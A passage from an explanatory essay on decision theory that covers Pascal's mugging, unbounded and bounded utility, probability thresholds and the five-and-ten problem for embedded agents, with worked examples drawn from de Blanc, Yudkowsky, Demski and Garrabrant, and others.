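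She may suspect that some other use of five dollars has a better chance of saving a googolplex people. For instance, a child she saves from malaria might grow up to discover the other dimensions. This may give her a reason to refuse the mugger, but the underlying problem remains, because her choice of charity now depends on which one is more likely to lead to other dimensions.

### Expected utilities that have no value

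The problem arises even without a mugger, because an agent who uses the simplicity prior gives some probability to every hypothesis about what her actions might cause, including those in which posting a letter saves a googolplex lives. Suppose a simple hypothesis involves 10 lives and has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If each further level in a tower of tens takes ten more bits to describe, each level divides the probability by about 1,000.

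| Lives at stake | Probability | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁹ |
| 10^10 | 10⁻³³ | 10⁻²³ |
| 10^(10^10) | 10⁻³⁶ | 10^9,999,999,964 |

Each row after that is incomparably larger than the one before, so the sum never settles down.

A harsher penalty for complexity would not help. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves this for an agent about to try something new, which he represents as giving an untested input k to an unknown function. The agent's hypotheses are all the computable functions that fit her observations so far, and their programs are numbered. De Blanc assumes that some computable rule takes a program's number and gives a positive lower limit on its probability. This limit may fall arbitrarily fast as the numbers increase. He also assumes that utility is unbounded in a way that a computer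 can track.

Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for k, counting only programs that finish. No computable function F exceeds B for every x. If one did, someone could write a program that looks up its own number p in the list and outputs F(p). Then B(p) would be at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption. So B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.

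Now take the program that produces the record B(x) and use it to build a hypothesis. The hypothesis agrees with everything the agent has observed, and for the new input it yields an outcome whose utility is at least B(x) in size. By the assumption about probabilities, it has a probability of at least 1/q(x) for some computable function q. Since B(x) is at least q(x) infinitely often, infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least

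B(x) × 1/q(x) ≥ 1

in size to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent who acts and observes repeatedly. If the utility of what she may observe is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility, including the policy of refusing all muggers. This is worse than the St Petersburg game, where the sum was infinite in one direction. A comment in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* says it is also worse than the mugging itself, because an agent can always pay the mugger, although that advice is unpopular, but has no comparable response to an undefined sum.

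De Blanc lists the assumptions of his theorem that one could drop. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or she could value things in the world instead of her own perceptions, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Her utility function could also be impossible to compute. For example, if she valued a sequence of perceptions by the length of the shortest program that produces it, her utility would have no limit, but every policy would have a finite expected utility. The simplest change is to bound her utility.

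### A floor under the mugger's probability

An agent who wants to keep her utility unlimited has to give the mugger's claim a probability of about one in a googolplex or less. But the same physics that was supposed to rule out his claim can be used to argue that she can't honestly give it so low a probability.

Suppose the sky splits open and the mugger pulls her through a portal. For several days she travels with him between dimensions while he rescues people, just as he said he would. Ordinary physics can explain these experiences, because particles in empty space can, very rarely, come together by chance into a brain that is having them and seems to remember a whole life. Physicists call this a *Boltzmann brain*. By one estimate, which goes back to the physicist Sean Carroll, the probability that a given lump of matter forms a brain in her present state is about e^(−10⁶⁶). If the adventure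 contains about 10¹² bits of information, the probability that the brain's random experiences match it is 2^(−10¹²).

Let T be the hypothesis that the mugger is telling the truth, C the hypothesis that she is a chance brain, and E the adventure. If she would end up thinking T more likely than C, then by Bayes' rule

P(E|T)·P(T) > P(E|C)·P(C).

Since P(E|T) is at most one,

P(T) > 2^(−10¹²) × e^(−10⁶⁶) ≈ 10^(−4 × 10⁶⁵).

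That is an extremely small number, but it is far larger than one in a googolplex, because 4 × 10⁶⁵ is far smaller than 10¹⁰⁰. The floor also does not change when the mugger raises his offer.

The argument works only if she gives some credence to a physics in which such brains can form, and if Carroll's estimate is roughly right. The margin for error is wide, because even if the exponent were a billion billion times larger, the floor would still be above one in a googolplex.

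It also needs T to include everything the mugger promised, which is a much weaker premise. A few days of travel could show her portals, other dimensions and perhaps a million rescues, but not a googolplex of them. So she might come to believe in his powers while still doubting the number. A defender of the floor can reply that if the mugger has been right about everything she could check, she needs a special reason to doubt the rest at odds of a googolplex to one.

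Finally, the argument assumes that how she would respond to an imagined adventure determines what she must believe today. Yudkowsky rejects this step in a similar argument. He says that if the sky really opened, he would conclude that he had been wrong to find the story so improbable, and would change his starting probabilities instead of updating from them. Merely imagining this doesn't oblige him to change them now. He admits that this is inconsistent under probability theory, but thinks it is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power, who can't foresee everything his assumptions imply.

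### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson offered a reason to doubt the claimed number in particular. If N people's lives depend on one person's choice, then very few of those involved can be the one who chooses. Yudkowsky makes this more precise by supposing that at most ten people can share responsibility for an event, and at most ten such events can determine any one person's fate. Then the chance that a randomly chosen person is responsible for the fate of N others is at most 100/N. He calls this the *leverage penalty*.

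With this penalty the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, because the N people and the 1/N probability cancel. But by itself the penalty is too weak. If the agent's probability is exactly 1/N, paying five dollars saves one life on average, which is a bargain. And if she adds up hypotheses for every N, each contributes (1/N) × N = 1, so the sum diverges just as it did in the St Petersburg game. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the simplicity prior. If K is the number of bits a hypothesis takes to describe, the sum becomes

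Σ 2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = Σ 2^(−K),

which is at most one. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply here, because the penalty depends on how large a program's output is, and no computable rule can put a limit on that from the program's number.

The main objection is that the agent would have to reject evidence that ought to convince anyone. Yudkowsky calls such an agent a *Pascal's Muggle*. Even after the mugger tears open the sky, she says that he can't save a googolplex people, because the prior probability is one in a googolplex. Nothing he does could change her mind, because she would need evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 10^(10¹⁰⁰). Yudkowsky estimates that all the evidence a person can take in over a century could shift them by a factor of at most 10^(10²⁶).

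Yudkowsky also gives an example without a mugger, in which a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit all the telescope data. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, who will exist only if humanity doesn't destroy itself first. That would give everyone alive today enormous leverage, so her colleague declares the equations far too improbable to believe. This seems a stronger objection than the hole in the sky, since the colleague rejects ordinary physics because of what it would let people do much later.

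Part of the objection disappears at smaller scales. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The penalty puts the chance of being one of those humans at about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes only 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes deliver about a million bits a second. The agent can therefore believe that she lives early in Earth's history and that a great deal depends on it.

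For a googolplex, the reply is that she can act on the evidence without believing the conclusion. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. Her probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10⁹/N, and paying would now save a billion lives on average. So she pays, while still saying that he is almost certainly lying. Before the sky opened, she had no such reason to pay. The colleague could also keep working to keep humanity alive while rejecting the equations that make humanity's survival so important. The reply gives sensible behavior in both cases, but it leaves the colleague with the wrong theory of dark energy. Yudkowsky is uneasy about it too, and calls the problem "wide-open".

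The penalty also depends on there being many people, so it doesn't apply if the mugger threatens one person with suffering of intensity 3↑↑↑3, as the comment in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out. Yudkowsky's version can count moments of experience instead of people, which would cover a victim who suffers for a very long time but wouldn't obviously cover a single moment of extreme pain.

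One could instead penalize hypotheses that take a lot of time or memory to compute, since simulating a googolplex people takes a great deal of both. Yudkowsky considered this penalty in 2007 and called it a hack. It would raise the probability an agent assigns to the galaxies being tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation than real galaxies.

Pascal could also allow for errors in his own arithmetic. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a friend who gives Pascal this advice. The two discuss how far it would help him avoid future muggings. An allowance of a fixed size would not be enough, since the mugger could promise a reward large enough to outweigh it.

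### A limit on utility

If no outcome can be worth more than some amount M, an outcome with probability p can add at most pM to an action's expected utility. The sums then always converge, and the mugger can't always offset a low probability by promising more. Whether Pascal keeps his wallet still depends on M. With his probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and a limit of 10¹⁵ happy days, no promise is worth more than a tenth of a day to him, so he refuses. With a limit of 10¹⁸ days, a promise can be worth up to 100 days to him, so he pays.

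A low limit on utility can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a coin flip will decide between one happy day for the agent and a trillion days of torture for everyone. Each happy day is worth one unit of utility to her, and a trillion days of universal torture is already within half a unit of the worst score her utility scale allows. Someone offers to change the stakes to two happy days or endless torture for everyone. The extra day adds 0.5 to her expected utility, and the endless torture subtracts at most 0.25, so she accepts. A higher limit would prevent this choice, but the same problem occurs close to any limit.

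The proposal also replaces the values of Bostrom's Pascal without settling what he should do given the values he has. He thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, however many he already has, and many people feel the same about saving lives.

Bounding utility also doesn't guarantee that the agent has a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, with a general utility function. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by waiting one more step. This can happen even when utility is bounded, for instance if acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never acting is worth 0. To ensure a best policy exists, the paper requires utility to be *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the very distant future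 make little difference. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is also bounded.

### A threshold on probability

Pascal gives the mugger's promise a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below all the thresholds proposed for the St Petersburg game, so an agent with any of them keeps the wallet. It is only about five times smaller than Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Pascal thought there was 1 chance in a quadrillion that the mugger had magic powers, and divided this by ten because a real magician might still break his promise. If he had trusted magicians completely, the probability would have been above Monton's threshold and he would have paid.

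A threshold makes the expected utility finite, since only a limited number of hypotheses can have a probability above it. But its position matters far more here than in the St Petersburg game, because the hypotheses just above it determine everything the agent does. In the table of towers, a threshold of 10⁻³⁴ keeps only the first two rows, whose expected lives add up to almost nothing. A threshold of 10⁻³⁷ also keeps the third row, which adds an expected 10^9,999,999,964 lives.

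A threshold also makes her ignore ordinary long shots, as it did with the driver's seat belt. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives the example of pilots, who train for emergencies that most of them will never see. Perhaps one building in a million collapses each year, or fewer, and engineers work hard to keep the rate that low. Nobody considers these precautions a case of Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky complains that people began to use the term for any appeal with high stakes, even when the probability wasn't low, and says he regrets inventing it.

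### Accepting long shots and refusing muggers

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, compares two offers. In the first, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the second, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She will release it for your pocket change, but only if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the first and accept the second. Expected utility can't distinguish between them, and neither can a probability threshold if both probabilities are below it.

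His explanation is that snow in Los Angeles would be a surprise, but it fits our understanding of the world, whereas a working spell would force us to give that understanding up. At first he measures how far an outcome departs from the agent's model of the world and lets her ignore outcomes that are far enough away. This goes wrong when she is unsure which model is right. Suppose there are three possible events and she may ignore any whose average distance is over 100. Two of the models have a probability of 0.49 each. One puts the first event at distance 1 and the third at 200, the other does the reverse, and both put the second event at 100. A third model, with a probability of 0.02, puts the second event at 1 and the other two at 200. The average distance is

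0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 200 = 102.49

for the first and third events, and

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 100 = 98.02

for the second. She may therefore ignore the first and third events and treat the second as certain, although the only model that favors it has a probability of 2%.

Kaczmarek's final rule uses the probabilities of the models instead. An outcome is *outlandish* if it happens only in models that the agent hardly believes and that together have a tiny share of her credence. She may ignore outlandish outcomes, though she doesn't have to, and she weighs everything else by expected value. Snow at dawn happens in models she believes, so she has to consider it, however unlikely it is. The spell works only in models she hardly believes, so she may ignore the possibility that it works and refuse to hand over her change.

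This rule avoids the Muggle's problem because it changes what the agent may ignore when she acts, not what she believes. Her probability for the mugger's powers can therefore be small without being as low as one in a googolplex. If the sky opens, she gives more credence to models that include magic, so the offer is no longer outlandish and she has to take it seriously. She then faces the original calculation again, with a much higher probability and the same googolplex at stake.

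The rule still needs a threshold for what counts as a "tiny" share of credence. It can also exclude dangers that deserve investigation. Particle colliders could destroy the Earth only if some physical theory that hardly anyone believes turned out to be true. Kaczmarek's rule would let physicists ignore that danger without working out whether cosmic-ray collisions had already provided a test of it. The mugger's threat and the collider's danger both depend on improbable physics, and the main difference is that the collider's danger has a mechanism someone can investigate.

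A mugger doesn't need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, relying on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute but real chance that an everyday action will affect it. None of this is outlandish, so the descendant can't ignore it under Kaczmarek's rule. Kaczmarek argues that our understanding of the world limits what any one person can do, so a mugger who keeps raising his offer must eventually resort to fantasy. But that limit is very high. If the future could hold 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, then 1 chance in 10⁶⁰ of saving it is worth 10²⁰ centuries in expectation, far more than the value of a pint. A better reply is that buying the pint seems as likely to harm the future as to help it. Even a slight imbalance would matter at these stakes, but it is up to the mugger to show which way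 it goes.

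## The five-and-ten problem: improbable acts of the agent itself

Pascal had to estimate how likely the mugger was to keep his promise. An agent that knows enough about itself can also predict its own actions, and it will find some of them very unlikely or impossible. If it reasons incorrectly about those actions, it may reject the best one.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It is *embedded*, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about, so it can work out facts about its own program. One reasonable-looking design for such an agent takes the $5 bill.

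### A proof that makes itself true

The agent is a short program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

where A is the bill it takes, U is the money it ends up with, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. Since the $10 bill really is worth more, the agent seems certain to take it.

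The arrow is the logician's "if … then", which is false only when the first half is true and the second half is false. So if an agent doesn't take the $10, both "if I take the $10, I get nothing" and "if I take the $10, I get a million" are true of it.

Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

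1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
2. The agent will then take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The world will pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent won't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

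Löb's theorem is surprising because "if it has a proof, it is true" seems harmless to believe about any statement. The derivation uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P". The notation □X means "X has a proof".

- Suppose L has a proof. The system can then also prove that L has a proof, and by combining the two it can prove P. So □L → □P.
- The agent has already shown that □P → P. So □L → P.
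- But □L → P is just L, so the system has now proved L. It can therefore prove □L, and P follows.

The derivation needs only three properties of a proof system, listed in *The Unprovability of Consistency*. If the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. It proves that whenever A → B and A are both provable, so is B. And it proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that the statement is provable.

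The agent has made no logical mistake. It takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and what it proved is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*, and point out that further thought won't help the agent, because it has no false belief to correct.

This agent is admittedly slightly rigged, since only a proof in favor of the $5 can change its default choice. A fairer agent would act on the first proof it found about the value of both bills. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 here, because the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the world's code to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof grows longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

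*Issue with the 5 10 problem* objects to the step from "P has a proof" to "the agent will take the $5", because a proof may exist that the agent's search never reaches. The objection is fair for any agent whose search is short, but limited resources don't always prevent the loop. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

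### Defying the proof

One repair is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes a different one. If the agent could prove that it would take the $5, it would take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore has no such proof. It also has no proof that the agent would get nothing by taking the $10, because the agent can prove that it would get $10, and together the two proofs would show that it won't take the $10.

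*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) recommends the same defiance for another reason. If an agent goes along with spurious proofs, an adversary can make it take any action by presenting it with one.

The rule has to cover the agent's self-knowledge in every form. In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's post *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant imagines an agent that finds theorems in random order. It might miss "I take the $5" but find "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and complete the loop from there. He also describes an agent whose twin runs the same code and faces the same choice. Both get nothing if they choose differently. If the agent ignores only proofs about itself, it can still prove that its twin takes the $5.

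Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe a procedure that gets a similar result without a separate rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action for which it can prove "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Suppose it could prove that it won't take a certain action. Since a false statement implies anything, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then have to take either that action, which would contradict the proof, or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. So unless the procedure gets the best outcome, there is no action it can prove it won't take.

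This protection works only when the procedure analyzes itself. If it analyzes a program that always takes the lowest of three prizes, it may find that the middle prize would have been best, because the program provably never takes it. The procedure also must determine whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do, and it fails when the outcome is random.

### Dividing by the probability of an act

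An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has the same trouble in another form. One way to evaluate an act is to ask what the world is probably like given that the agent performs it:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a)·u(o), with P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a).

If the agent is certain that it won't perform a, then P(a) = 0 and the fraction is 0/0. In the earlier cases, the agent could safely ignore an event with a probability of zero because it multiplied the event's value by that probability. Here it divides by the probability of its own act, so a probability of zero leaves the act's value undefined.

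*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a woman who can take $1 or $100 and is certain she will take the $1. She can't evaluate an action she is certain she won't take, so she leaves out the $100 and takes the $1, as she expected. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is especially prone to this because it gives every logical truth a probability of one, so if it knows its own code, it already knows what it will do.

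The usual reply is that nobody is completely certain what they will do, because a cosmic ray could strike their brain and make them do the opposite of what they decided. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which anyone affected by such a ray must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the woman almost never decides to take the $100, then a ray is probably the cause whenever she does take it. She therefore expects to lose $900 overall by taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

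How she values the $100 depends on the ratio between two minute probabilities, that of deciding to take it and that of a ray.

| Chance of deciding on the $100, compared with a ray | Chance of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | −$900 |
| Equal | 50% | −$400 |
| 10 times | 9% | $9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | $99 |

If the chance of a ray is 1 in a trillion, she will take the $100 as long as she thinks there is a 1 in 100 billion chance that she will decide to. An agent that set both probabilities to zero because they fall under Buffon's threshold would lose their ratio, which is the only information that matters here, and be back at 0/0. She also tends to do what she expects of herself, whether that is taking the $1 or the $100.

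The method can go wrong even when no act is improbable. In Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent, and who knows whether there is a scandal, asks it for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the request arrives, the agent calculates that a scandal is certain if it refuses and impossible if it pays, so it pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that always pays loses $100.2 million on average, and one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

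### Taking every action now and then

An agent can avoid dividing by zero if it actually takes every action occasionally. Researchers call this *epsilon-exploration*, where epsilon is the minimum probability of each action, not a threshold below which the agent ignores something. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and takes the $10 one time in a hundred will soon see that doing so gets it $10.

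The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, because it could then treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule, in which an agent that becomes too sure it will take an action takes a different one.

Exploration is cheap when a mistake costs $5, but Garrabrant points out that an exploring agent will sometimes take actions it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking such an action at each decision, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 decisions.

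Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action may have different results when taken at random than when taken as a rule. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft may go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent learns from exploration that stealing benefits it. If it then plans to steal whenever it can, the interviewer will see this in the code and have good reason not to hire it.

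Garrabrant gives a case that is easier to calculate. An agent and a predictor each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its choice. It plays heads if the agent's chance of heads is below one half, and tails otherwise. Suppose the agent plays tails 99% of the time and explores heads 1% of the time. The predictor plays heads, so the agent loses whenever it plays tails and wins whenever it explores. If the agent concludes that heads is better and plays it 99% of the time, the predictor switches to tails, and the agent still wins only 1% of its games. The agent would win half its games by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, but it would never learn this by comparing the results of heads and tails.

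### Cutting the act off from its causes

*Causal decision theory* replaces "given that I do this" with "if I were to make this happen". In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent draws a causal graph with its own action as a node. To evaluate an action, it cuts the links leading into that node, sets the node to that action, and works out the effects. This is an *intervention*, written do(a), and the agent uses P(o | do(a)) in place of P(o | a).

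An agent can use an intervention to evaluate an action even if the action is unlikely or impossible. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent sets its action to "take the $10" and finds that it receives $10. The woman who can take $100 cuts the link from the cosmic ray to her action, so she still puts the chance of a ray at one in a trillion and values taking the money at almost exactly $100. The stock-trading agent's estimate of the chance of a scandal doesn't change when it considers paying, so it keeps its money.

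The planners in the earlier cases work in much the same way. A transition model T(s, a, s′) gives the results of every action, whether or not the agent will ever take it. The commuter's model gave the road a value even on mornings when she was sure to take the steps. But the designers of such models decide from outside the problem where the agent ends and its world begins. An embedded agent has to decide this itself, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the task.

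Soares and Fallenstein see two limits to the method. First, nobody has a general recipe for drawing the graph. A detailed description of a computer contains transistors, not a node called "the agent's action", and the agent may run on several machines at once. Drawing the graph therefore means simplifying the description, which is already a form of pruning and can remove something important. For example, if some actions take more computation than others and the machine might overheat, a graph without transistors may omit that danger.

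The other limit appears when something in the world runs the same program as the agent or can predict it. Suppose two identical agents must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that intervenes on its own action treats its copy's action as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1 instead of 2. The agent has given weight to outcomes in which identical programs act differently, which is logically impossible. Many decision theorists still think defecting is rational, because the agent's choice can't cause its copy's.

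Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the agent intervene on the output of its decision procedure. Because this output controls both copies, the agent compares only the payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 for mutual defection, and it cooperates. To do this, the agent needs a graph of which facts depend logically on which others. Even an exact copy is hard to recognize if its code is in another programming language, and many cases are less clear. If the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4, but the agent can work this out only if its graph includes the partial dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding such dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

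### Imagining someone else in your place

People rarely have trouble with the five-and-ten problem. Someone sure of taking the $10 may find it odd to imagine taking the $5, perhaps thinking "I'd have to be blind", but still takes the $10. A suggestion from 2026 is that agents could get the same result by simulating themselves as if they were someone else. You can work out what a stranger would get by taking either bill without knowing which one she will take. People already seem to treat their future selves a little like other people, for instance when they set an alarm for a future self who may not want to get up.

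*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) shows that certain idealized agents can form consistent predictions of one another, including an endless series of predictions about each other's predictions. An agent might be able to use the same methods on its other possible selves if it could treat them as separate agents.

The difficulty is deciding how far the imagined person should differ from the agent. If she is an exact copy, the agent knows what she will do, and the original problem returns. If she differs only by having taken the other bill, the most likely explanation may again be a fault in her circuits. A commenter on the 2018 post proposed reasoning about someone almost like you but just different enough to choose differently, and Garrabrant replied, "Sure. How do you do that?" The newer suggestion doesn't resolve this, because it doesn't specify what it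 takes for an agent to treat part of itself as external. It is attractive mainly because it would let the agent use abilities it needs anyway.

Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and presents two replacements in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. This removes the theorem that the spurious proof relies on, but the agent still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took the $10.

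### The hot stove

The same mistake can occur without any self-referring proofs. A cook assigns almost no probability to burning her hand on a hot stove, and she is right only because she looks at the burner before she wipes it. The chance of a burn depends on whether she checks, unlike the chance of the flat tire that FF-Replan ignored, which was the same on any given move whichever road the planner chose.

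Suppose looking takes 0.1 minutes and a burn is as bad as losing 2,000 minutes. Each time she wipes the stove, the chance of a burn is 1 in 100,000 if she looks and 1 in 50 if she doesn't. She uses Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

In the first step, she estimates the probability of a burn as 1 in 100,000, because she always looks. This is below her threshold, so she drops the burn from her list of outcomes. In the second step, she decides whether to go on looking. With no burn on the list, looking takes 0.1 minutes and has no benefit, so she stops looking.

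The chance of a burn is now 1 in 50, two thousand times higher than the figure she used to dismiss it. The true comparison is

looking: −0.1 − 2,000/100,000 = −0.12 minutes,

not looking: −2,000/50 = −40 minutes.

She is more likely than not to burn herself within 35 wipes. If she then starts looking again and bases her estimate of the risk on recent experience, that estimate will fall back below the threshold, and she may repeat the cycle.

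Her mistake was to decide whether to take the precaution using a probability that assumed she would take it. She should have estimated the probability of a burn under each option separately, and ignored the burn only if both probabilities were below the threshold. The probability without looking is 1 in 50, which is above the threshold. Ignoring it means δ = 0.02, so the bound δR allows an error of up to 40 minutes, far more than the 0.1 minutes she hoped to save.

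This differs from the handrail on the commuter's steps, where the chance of a fall was below the threshold with or without the precaution. A lower threshold would have helped the commuter, but it would help the cook only until she found a better precaution, because a more effective precaution leaves a smaller risk, which is easier to dismiss. A nuclear operator who stopped inspecting a reactor vessel because vessels almost never burst would be making the same mistake as the cook, since the inspections are part of the reason vessels rarely burst.

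To compare the options, the cook has to know what would happen if she didn't look, though she always looks. She could find out by trying it, but she would get burned about once in every fifty tries. She doesn't need to, because she knows how heat affects skin and can work out what would happen if she touched the stove, however unlikely she is to touch it. An agent that learns only from its own careful behavior lacks this knowledge, and in its records the stove will almost never burn anyone.

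An agent can also go wrong by treating a likely result of her own actions as certain. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as events that are likely, but only if she acts to make them happen. The commuter is almost certain to reach the station each morning. If she ignored the small chance of not getting there, she would see no reason to leave the house.
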